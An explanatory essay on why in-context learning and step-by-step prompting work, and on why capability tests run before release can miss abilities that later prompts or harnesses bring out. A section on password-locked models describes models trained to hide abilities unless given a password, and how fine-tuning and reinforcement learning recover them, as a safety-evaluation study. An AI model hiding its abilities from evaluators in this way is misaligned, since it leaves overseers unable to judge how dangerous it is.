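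This theory predicts that one-layer models will gain in-context learning if their heads have access to which token came before each position, which they normally lack. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to provide this information, and in-context learning appeared in one-layer models and arrived earlier in deeper ones. Removing induction heads from small trained models also greatly reduced in-context learning.

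The evidence for large models was mostly correlations and a few striking examples. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model continued repeated sequences of random tokens, as any induction head does, but also matched words in a German sentence to their English and French equivalents. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination.

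Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the heads responsible for predicting the 500th token of a text differ from those responsible for solving a task from a few examples. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples illustrate. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with unshuffled answers. If this made the correct answer more probable, the head was carrying information about the task.

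Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy fell sharply without function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling induction heads had more effect on the gap in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore seem to have explained a broader kind of in-context learning than few-shot prompting. The two mechanisms may still be related, because many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction heads help function-vector heads develop.

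Induction heads seem essential for some repetitive material. According to *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance on artificial sequences when these heads were disabled, though a 3-billion-parameter model still did better than chance. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length would make it take about four times as long. This result is about training and doesn't help with writing prompts.

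### Gradient descent inside the model

Developers train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a model's layers do something equivalent with the examples in a prompt, as if training a small temporary model.

The simplest temporary model predicts y as w × x, with a single weight w. For N examples, one step of gradient descent changes w by

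Δw = −(η/N) × Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and answer of example i, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Let the examples be 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and let the question be 3. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.4, one step gives w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.

An attention layer can get the same result without calculating w. It compares the question with each example by multiplying their inputs, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. It then multiplies each example's answer by the matching number, adds the results and scales the sum by 0.2 to get 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that this equivalence holds in general for one step on linear problems, if the attention layer leaves out the softmax function that real models use.

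The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single attention layers on random regression problems with ten examples each, and the layers' predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step, even on inputs outside the training range. Deeper models did better than one ordinary gradient step per layer and behaved like an improved version of the method. When each input and its answer came as separate tokens, a two-layer model first combined them and then did as well as one gradient step, not two. So the theory correctly predicted what these small models would learn. Von Oswald and colleagues limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

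The gradient-descent account fits language models less well. The order of the examples doesn't change the sum in the formula, so it shouldn't change the predictions of a model that worked this way. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared LLaMA-7B's predictions from eight news examples with the results of three forms of gradient descent, and found that the in-context predictions depended far more on order. Researchers disagree even about regression problems. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which also uses information about how the slope of the error changes. The gradient-descent account is good evidence that a network can contain a learning procedure, but there is little reason to think that GPT-3 used this one to sort film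 reviews.

### What written steps allow a transformer to compute

Theories of why written steps help start from the fixed number of layers in a transformer, the type of network behind all these models. Nye and colleagues argued in 2021 that each token a model writes gives it another pass through those layers. Theorists have since worked out how much difference the extra passes make.

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 1, then 4 and 3. The ball moves to 5, 1, 3 and finally 4. The same swaps in reverse order would leave it in position 5, so counting how often each position comes up isn't enough to find the ball. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap needs only that position and the next swap to work out where the ball goes next, however long the list is.

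A model that answers without writing out steps has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which would take about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed.

Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), studied how the number of steps a transformer writes affects which problems it can solve. With no steps, it can solve only problems that take a fixed number of rounds of parallel work, however long the input is. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, it can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the positions of the ball. If the number of steps can grow as a power of the input's length, such as its square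 or cube, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

The table gives the formal versions for an input of length n. The results assume idealised transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with n.

| Written steps | Formal result | Meaning of the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within TC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, whose gates can take majority votes |
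| About log n | Within L | Programs whose working memory grows with log n |
| About n | Includes all regular languages | Patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Programs whose running time is polynomial in n |

Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than a neighbouring class called NC¹. If it is, the cup problem with five cups lies outside TC⁰. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, used a similar argument for more familiar mathematics. They showed that a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations of every length, unless its size grows impractically fast. It can do both if it writes out the steps. They also covered dynamic programming, which solves a large problem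 by storing the answers to smaller ones.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) extends the argument to numbers of fixed precision and reports that steps helped shallow transformers on inherently serial problems in practice. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises it, without steps these problems would need a number of layers that grows in proportion to their length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, adds that with unlimited steps a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the proofs, the transformer typically uses its written tokens to track the machine's state and memory contents. Theorists have also begun to calculate the minimum number of steps particular problems require.

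These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they do not explain mistakes on short problems well. GPT-3 has 96 layers, far more than the ten rounds needed to merge 1,000 swaps, and the muffin problem contains only three operations. Something other than the proven limit must explain why models of that size failed at short sums. The theorems also prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM gained nothing on GSM8K from writing steps.

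The theory predicts that steps help with long calculations and do little for questions that need one remembered fact. Sprague and colleagues found roughly this in 2024, but Wei and colleagues' results had suggested it before the theorems existed. The theory also implies, less obviously, that the steps needn't be words. A looped transformer sends its internal values through the same layers again without writing anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), theorists have shown that such a model can do any deterministic computation that written steps allow, with the same number of passes. Filler tokens also add computation, but they provide no written result for the next step to use.

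### Facts that rarely appear together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) looked to the training text, rather than the network, to explain why written steps help. For example, someone might ask a model about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model trained on these pages may do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

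In symbols, a model may have seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, the missing probability is

P(C|A) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) + P(C|not B) × P(not B|A)

If P(B|A) = 0.9, P(C|B) = 0.8 and P(C|not B) = 0.1, and C depends on A only through B, then P(C|A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that writes "B" or "not B" before answering will average about 0.73 over many runs, even if it has never seen A and C together.

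Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through the intermediate facts gives a less biased estimate than a direct guess, for an idealised model trained only on neighbouring pairs in such a chain. In their proof, the model has no information about pairs missing from its training data, so its direct guess gives each value of C a probability of 0.5. Its estimates for familiar pairs are also somewhat too close to 0.5. If each estimate combines the true probability, weighted at 90 per cent, with an even guess, weighted at 10 per cent, the three probabilities become 0.86, 0.77 and 0.14. Going through B then gives about 0.68, which is much closer than 0.5 to the true value of 0.73.

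They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. In the local condition, each training sample contained only variables that were close together in the network of influences. In another, the samples were also small groups, but they were drawn from a different network, so the variables in each group were mostly only weakly related. In the last, each sample contained nearly all the variables. The researchers tested the models on pairs of variables that never appeared together in any condition.

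Intermediate steps gave a clear improvement only in the local condition. Even in that condition, steps through irrelevant variables didn't help, while steps the model chose itself worked about as well as ideal steps chosen by the researchers. The models were almost perfectly accurate without any steps on related pairs that had appeared together in training. A locally trained model that used steps became very accurate after about 120 million tokens, whereas a model that saw nearly everything at once and answered directly needed more than three times as much training to match it.

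This theory's predictions have held up better than those of most others. It predicted that written steps would be useless for models trained on certain kinds of data, and Prystawski and colleagues created such data to test this. The theory also plausibly explains the muffin problem, since many web pages may contain 23 × 3 = 69, but hardly any contain 23, 3, 17, 2 and 103 together.

The evidence from real language models is mixed. Prystawski and colleagues expect steps to help with questions that connect topics rarely discussed together. Sprague and colleagues found that steps helped most models on StrategyQA, where a question might connect pears with density, but not on most other tasks outside mathematics and logic. Prystawski and colleagues also note that their worlds were very simple, and that their results apply more to steps a model writes without being shown examples than to few-shot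 prompts with worked solutions.

### How errors accumulate

Gwern gives a much simpler model in *NN Inner Monologue*. If a problem takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability P, and any mistake ruins the answer, then the whole solution succeeds with probability Pⁿ. With five steps, raising P from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of a correct solution from 59 to 95 per cent. A small gain in the reliability of each step can therefore raise the final score a lot, perhaps by more than using a much bigger language model would.

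The same arithmetic helps explain why small models gained little from written steps in 2022. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time will get a five-step solution right only 8 per cent of the time, so clearer steps can't make it reliable.

But Pⁿ doesn't explain why writing a step down should raise P. If P stayed the same, dividing a problem into more steps would only add chances to go wrong. P may rise because the model gets an extra pass through its layers, for instance, or because 23 × 3 is more familiar than the whole problem. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. If a model got each step right 90 per cent of the time and repaired half its mistakes, its success rate would in effect be 95 per cent per step, and it would get all five steps right 77 per cent of the time. Reasoning models do recheck their work, so their success rate needn't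 fall as fast as Pⁿ when problems get longer.

Gwern also guesses that early models did not write steps without being asked because people seldom show all their working in ordinary text, and a model trained to imitate that text tends to give the answer straight away. This is compatible with Prystawski and colleagues' theory, since separate pages can contain all the necessary facts even if no page connects them. Neither explanation predicted that a five-word request would be enough to make models write steps.

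### Familiar steps and unfamiliar problems

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) puts even more emphasis on training data. It hypothesizes that a model writes steps resembling those in its training text, so the steps should stop working when a problem differs too much from that text. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, then changed the kind of task, its length or the prompt format. The models' reasoning, which the paper calls a "brittle mirage", broke down as the test problems became less like the training data.

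The controlled experiments supported the hypothesis's predictions, but "mirage" is a strong word for the result. In Prystawski and colleagues' experiment, the models also learned only from artificial data, yet working in steps led them to accurate conclusions about pairs of variables that never appeared together in that data. The two findings are consistent if a model can combine familiar steps in new ways but has trouble when the steps themselves are unfamiliar. That limit would still allow a great deal of useful reasoning.

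It is also hard to apply the hypothesis to a large commercial model. In DataAlchemy, the researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. When a model has been trained on much of the web and then by reinforcement learning on many problems, outsiders can seldom tell how far a new question is from the training data. They can then explain any success by saying the question was close enough, and any failure by saying it was too far away. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to choose a measure of distance before seeing the model's answers.

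### Why theory cannot choose the wording

In Kojima and colleagues' comparison, "Let's think step by step" scored 21 points higher than "Let's think". The computational argument explains why both phrases would beat an immediate answer, but not why one beats the other, because under that argument any two phrases that produce the same steps are equivalent. The locality theory is about which intermediate facts are useful, and Gwern's formula is about how reliable the steps are. A researcher would have to know what the model writes after each phrase before using either one to compare phrases.

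Xie and colleagues' formula includes the effect of wording in the term p(task | prompt). They could calculate this probability for artificial text because they had built the process that generated it. For a real model, it depends on billions of weights and on training text that nobody has read in full. In practice, finding out how a phrase changes this probability requires running the model with that phrase, and a theory of wording is supposed to make that experiment unnecessary.

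The mechanisms proposed for few-shot prompting don't predict the effects of small formatting changes either. An induction head copies a colon as readily as a word, and gradient descent on numbers has nothing corresponding to punctuation, so neither account predicts that deleting two colons could greatly change Llama 2's score. McCoy and colleagues used the way models learn to predict text to correctly predict that some tasks and answers would be difficult, but they didn't predict which of two similar phrases would work better.

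Theory can still rule out some prompts, such as those that ask for the answer before the steps. It can also suggest using longer examples, which should identify a task better than very short ones, and steps that connect facts the model already knows well. But the sentence that APE found beat "Let's think step by step" on an instruction-tuned GPT-3 and lost to it on PaLM 2-L. Both models are transformers, so a theory that applies to all transformers cannot explain this result without also accounting for how the two differ.

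## What late discovery implies about measuring capability

In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon got GPT-3 to solve problems that it got wrong when it had to answer straight away, as OpenAI's own arithmetic tests required. GPT-3's weights were fixed when OpenAI released it, but a way of prompting that spread later raised its scores, so the tests at release must have understated what it could do. Nobody can list the prompts that people will think of next year, so today's tests may also understate what today's models can do.

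In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) used GPT-3 to warn that developers have limited awareness of a model's abilities when they decide whether to release it. He wrote that no known evaluation could rule out users again finding a way to get important behaviour that the developers did not know about. This matters most for dangerous abilities. A company might release a model because the model failed to help an amateur make a biological weapon in tests, then learn that it could have done so with a better prompt.

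Gwern wrote of GPT-3 that sampling can prove "the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Saying that a model can do a task means that some prompt gets it to do the task. A single working prompt proves this, but a failed prompt doesn't rule out that another would work. If a model fails a problem 300 times in a row with the same prompt, its chance of success with that prompt is probably below 1 per cent, because a model with a 1 per cent chance would fail all 300 attempts only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But those failures are much weaker evidence about how the model would do with a different prompt.

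A single success, like those in the screenshots of 2020, is still weak evidence of a general ability. Bowman adds that the model may have memorised the example, but he considers positive results on well-designed tests much more reliable than negative ones.

### How late the discovery was

Estimates of the delay vary widely. The researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* (2024), counts 19 months from the GPT-3 paper to the one by Wei and colleagues, and suggests that reliable evaluation before public release may not be possible. Bowman puts the discovery several months after GPT-3 became widely available. If the AI Dungeon posts count as the discovery, the delay was less than two months.

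The shorter delay weakens the case for pessimism. If people playing a game found the technique within weeks, a team of testers with the same access could plausibly have found it before release. But the players did not measure how much it helped. A company relying on published benchmark results would have missed the effect for most of the 19 months, even though the evidence was on public message boards.

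### Whether the same model improved

Kojima and colleagues raised accuracy by 61 points with "Let's think step by step", but they tested a retrained successor to GPT-3, so the gain is weak evidence about the original 2020 model. However, including worked steps in the prompt's examples raised the original model's accuracy on the same problems from 8 to 44 per cent. The 2020 model therefore had an ability that its release tests missed, though a smaller one than the 61-point gain suggests.

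### Whether the prompt supplied the answer

A prompt can contain so much help that its writer deserves the credit for a correct answer. If a prompt for the muffin problem states that 23 × 3 = 69 and 17 × 2 = 34, the model only has to add two numbers, so a correct answer is no evidence that it can multiply.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt would lead it to do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. For translating single words from French to English, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary isn't.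 A capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who doesn't know which prompts bring it out.

People can disagree about what is reasonable, but two checks help. The first is to write the prompt before seeing the questions and use it unchanged for all of them. "Let's think step by step" cannot contain the answers to 600 different word problems. Robertson's sessions with GPT-3 fail this check, because he chose each message after seeing the last reply. A prompt containing a dictionary would pass, so the second check is to give the same prompt to a much weaker model. If the weaker model does just as well, the prompt is probably supplying most of what the task requires. Wei and colleagues' worked examples pass this check too, since on GSM8K they did not improve the score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM but tripled that of the largest PaLM.

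Holtzman and Tan think it is a mistake to ask what a model can do in isolation. A language model only assigns probabilities to text, and it produces no answers until someone adds a prompt and a decoding method, such as greedy decoding. They argue that researchers can evaluate only this combination, because only the combination is a complete system. They compare evaluating a model to measuring a program's efficiency, which requires running the program on particular hardware. On this view, OpenAI's 2020 scores were correct for the combinations it tested, but it was a mistake to treat them as limits on what GPT-3 could do.

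This is a good rule for reporting scores, but it doesn't solve the safety problem. A company can't choose the prompts its users will write, so it needs to know how well the model would do with the best prompt anybody is likely to find. The scores of the combinations it has already tried give only a lower limit on that performance.

### The gap measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how much techniques of this kind add. A 10-point gain may be easy on one benchmark and hard on another, so they converted gains into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score. The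 compute-equivalent gain is then

CEG = C′ / C

A value of 5 means that the technique helped as much as training the model with five times the compute.

On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did better with solved examples than the 175-billion-parameter version did without any. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size, and the examples helped at least as much as increasing training compute by a factor of about 26 (175 / 6.7). On two other benchmarks, the equivalent factor was only about 2. For chain of thought, Davidson and colleagues compared two sizes of PaLM on GSM8K. The 62-billion-parameter model with worked steps beat the 540-billion-parameter model without them, so the equivalent factor was at least 540 / 62, or about 9.

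The table gives some of their estimates. The last column shows how many times more computation each answer takes.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, less elsewhere | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on some benchmarks, none on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
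| Writing 100 solutions and picking one with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Running the model as an agent that tests and revises its code | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |

Most of these numbers are lower limits, and estimating the actual values requires strong assumptions. The two PaLM models scored 9.6 and 17.9 per cent on GSM8K without steps, and the smaller one scored 29.9 per cent with them. If accuracy kept rising by 8.3 points each time compute grew 8.7-fold, a model without steps would need about 200 times the smaller model's compute to reach 29.9 per cent. Davidson and colleagues used the same kind of straight-line estimate for another technique and got one gain of 1,200,000-fold, but they thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.

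They ran no experiments of their own, and the benchmarks chosen for the papers they relied on may have made the new technique look better than it is. The largest PaLM was also undertrained for its size, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is and chain of thought more useful. Their estimates for chain of thought were much lower when they used results from the newer models that Lanham and colleagues tested. The measure can also mislead when more training barely improves performance on a benchmark, because even a small gain from a technique then appears equivalent to a huge amount of compute.

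The estimates are still a useful rough record of how much known techniques improved the models of 2020 to 2023. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. The record could help a developer decide how large to make the buffer if future techniques bring gains similar to past ones, which is not guaranteed.

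### Abilities hidden on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether a search for hidden abilities has found them all. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. In one experiment, they trained Deepseek-7B-Coder, a strong programming model, to give good solutions when the prompt contained a password and to imitate poor solutions from Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, when it didn't. They did the same for competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and the exam questions in MMLU. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

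Their main method was fine-tuning, a small amount of further training on a particular task. For tasks that required long answers, one good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A single solution could hardly teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one-letter answer contains little information. Fine-tuning on some subjects also tended to unlock others, even when each subject had its own password.

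Poor examples worked less well. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on solutions by Llama 7B, many of which were wrong, the models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Adding more of these solutions did not close the gap. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation that Anthropic published in 2024, which looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by training it on examples from an earlier Claude.

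When nobody can write good solutions but a program can recognise a correct answer, an evaluator can try reinforcement learning. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which was so bad at these problems that there were few correct solutions to reward.

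Fine-tuning would therefore have been a promising way to test GPT-3 in 2020. Evaluators wouldn't have had to search for the right phrase, but they would still have had to choose what a good answer should look like. An evaluator who trained the model only on final answers would have missed most of the ability that Cobbe and colleagues brought out by training a smaller GPT-3 on full solutions.

The planted abilities may also be easier to recover than natural ones. The researchers had trained the models to do these tasks well, so the good behaviour was probably easy to elicit, and a password is a very simple condition. In an experiment with small models, unlocking took two to four times as many examples when the models had learned the password rule from the start of training rather than later. The experiments also can't show how fine-tuning compares with clever prompting, because the researchers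 made no special effort to make the models resist such prompting. Evaluators can still use planted abilities as a minimum test, because if a method can't recover an ability known to be present, its failure to find others is weak evidence that they are absent.

### Repeating the prompt

Researchers have continued to find simple techniques. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave the model two copies of each prompt in a single text. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, in February and March 2025.

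They had a reason to expect this to work. In most language models, each position in the text can draw only on earlier positions. One of their tasks gives a list of 50 names and then asks for the 25th. When the model first processes the list, it has no information about which name it will need. The second copy of the list follows the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question while processing the names.

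On this task, repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21 to 97 per cent. The researchers designed the task to show off the method, and gains on ordinary benchmarks were smaller. But across 70 combinations of model and test, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 and significantly reduced it in none. At the threshold they used, a change with no effect would produce about three or four significant improvements and as many significant declines. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not improve performance, so the extra length was not the cause.

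*Asking Again and Again* (2024) reported that repeating questions neither improved nor worsened performance on three question-answering datasets. Leviathan and colleagues note that this experiment repeated only the question, not the rest of the prompt. That may explain why the results differ. When the question follows a passage, the model can already use the passage as it processes the question, so a second copy of the question adds little. Repeating the passage after the question lets the model process the passage with the question in context for the first time.

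Repetition usually did not make the answers longer or slower, and it required no access to the model's weights, so anyone could have tried it years earlier. The prompt engineer with the duplicated email had stumbled on something similar. The cause may have been different, since a third copy did not help him but often helped a lot with the list of names.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people. To run the test, evaluators need a harness, which is software that shows the model the state of the game, passes its moves back to the game, and determines what information the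 model keeps between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations so that they still fit in the context window. The table gives the scores at each reasoning effort setting.

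| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the Standard harness, the score depended heavily on the reasoning setting, although "none" did better than "low". The Provider Adapter brought it close to perfect at every setting, raising it by more than 60 points even when reasoning was set to "none". If that setting left little hidden reasoning to preserve, how the harness handled the game's history may explain much of the difference. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, costing about $17,000 at maximum effort, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness.

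OpenAI had described the problem six weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the diagnosis.

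Unlike with GPT-3, nobody had to discover a new technique. OpenAI had already trained its models to work with these settings and used them in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product. The scores were low because the models were tested in conditions different from normal use, so an evaluator could have avoided the problem by asking the developer how the model was meant to run.

The Standard harness is still useful because it lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. TNW had made the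 same mistake in its coverage of the launch.

ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results. Holtzman and Tan's argument implies something close to this, since each score describes a model run in a particular way. The higher score is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what Astra can do in these games. An evaluator with only the Standard harness would have scored Astra 37 points too low.

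### How training has narrowed the gap

Training now does much of what careful wording did in 2022, so asking a reasoning model for steps adds little, as the Wharton group found. Prompt repetition also helped much less when Leviathan and colleagues asked their models to think step by step: it helped in only 5 of 28 tests, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They observe that models trained by reinforcement learning often learn to repeat parts of the user's request, which would give them some of the same benefit. But the models in this experiment reasoned because the prompt asked them to, so the result is only indirect evidence about reasoning models.

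If developers train a model to use a technique, tests of that model will normally include the technique's benefit. An evaluator in 2026 is therefore unlikely to miss the gain from step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI missed in 2020. But those tests don't measure how much other techniques could add. The ARC-AGI-3 scores also show that a harness can remove some of the gain from training.

The gap also appears when researchers test how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. Counting before the answer nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on some questions, so a test without such filler tokens would have made the model look much weaker than it was. Any estimate of this ability depends on which prompting tricks the testers tried.

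### What would limit the remaining uncertainty

Probability explains why the best prompt is usually found after release. Suppose testers try n prompts before release and users try m afterwards, all drawn at random from the same pool. Each prompt is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that a user finds it is m / (n + m). If users try ten times as many prompts as testers, the chance is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

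That prompt may be only slightly better than the best one the testers found. If prompts' true accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 1,000 prompts will be about 6.5 points above the average and the best of a million about 9.7, so a search a thousand times larger would add only about 3 points. Testers who try many wordings can therefore estimate fairly tightly the most that further rewording will achieve.

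Testing many prompts of one kind can't establish an upper limit on the gains from new kinds. Someone who had tried thousands of phrases like Kojima and colleagues' "Abrakadabra!" would have seen a narrow range of low scores, and no sign of how much asking the model to reason could raise them.

Fine-tuning offers some protection against this, because good examples can bring out an ability even if nobody knows which prompt would. To measure how much, evaluators could hide a known ability behind a password in a copy of the model they are testing, then ask a separate team to recover it without the password. If the team recovers 95 per cent of the hidden ability, its failure to find a dangerous one is stronger evidence that the model has none than if it recovers 40 per cent.

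Researchers could also retest old models whenever somebody finds a new technique. The weights of an open model from 2023 haven't changed, so if its best score on a test has risen without further training, the increase shows how much the original testers missed. Retesting many models would replace the single example of GPT-3 with a record of how large such gaps usually are and how quickly they appear.

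A better prompt can add little to a score that is already high, such as Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities are harder to interpret, because a better technique could raise them a great deal. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may become unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the training examples. Evaluators would then have to rely more on reinforcement learning, which works only if the model sometimes succeeds and they can recognise when it does.

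## Whether trying prompts can be a science

The people who found the main techniques mostly tried something, saw that it worked and told others. In a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Holtzman and Tan argue that this kind of work can be a science. Critics have compared it to alchemy, or to rerunning an analysis until it gives the desired result.

### Prompt engineering and prompt science

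Holtzman and Tan think the critics have confused prompt engineering with prompt science. Prompt engineering looks for the best prompt for one model, task and dataset, often by brute force, without trying to understand why that prompt works. Prompt science uses prompts to discover and confirm regularities in how models behave, and its claims must be ones that an experiment could refute.

A company that tries 200 wordings and keeps the one that sorts its emails best is doing prompt engineering, since it makes no claim about anyone else's emails. Holtzman and Tan's example of a scientific claim is that "Let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Anyone can test this claim, and later tests narrowed it by showing that the sentence adds little to the accuracy of reasoning models.

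The same prompt can be part of engineering or science. The OPRO search that found the "deep breath" instruction was engineering. The claim that this instruction helps models in general would be scientific, and Battle and Gollapudi's results with Llama 2 are evidence against it.

Holtzman and Tan use two papers on GPT-4 to illustrate two kinds of prompt science, exploratory prompting and prompting studies. Their example of exploratory prompting is "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues tried out an early version of the model and found that it could write a small 3D game from scratch. "Embers of Autoregression", published later that year, is their example of a prompting study. It systematically varied tasks and answers to see when GPT-4 would fail.

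### Predicting which ciphers GPT-4 would fail to decode

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out which tasks should be hard for language models, given that developers train them to predict web text. Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" To decode a message, you count the same number of places back, so one procedure works for all 25 shifts.

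Some shifts are much more common on the web than others. People on forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. McCoy and colleagues confirmed in a large collection of web text that these three are the most common. They predicted that models would decode them best, because models have had more practice with them. Someone judging difficulty by the amount of counting would have expected a shift of 2 to be easier than 3 or 13.

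In the experiment, each prompt named the shift, gave one example and asked the model to decode a sentence from a news site. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of 100 sentences with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and 51 per cent with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3 per cent with any other shift, including 2 per cent with a shift of 2.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on other pairs of similar tasks.

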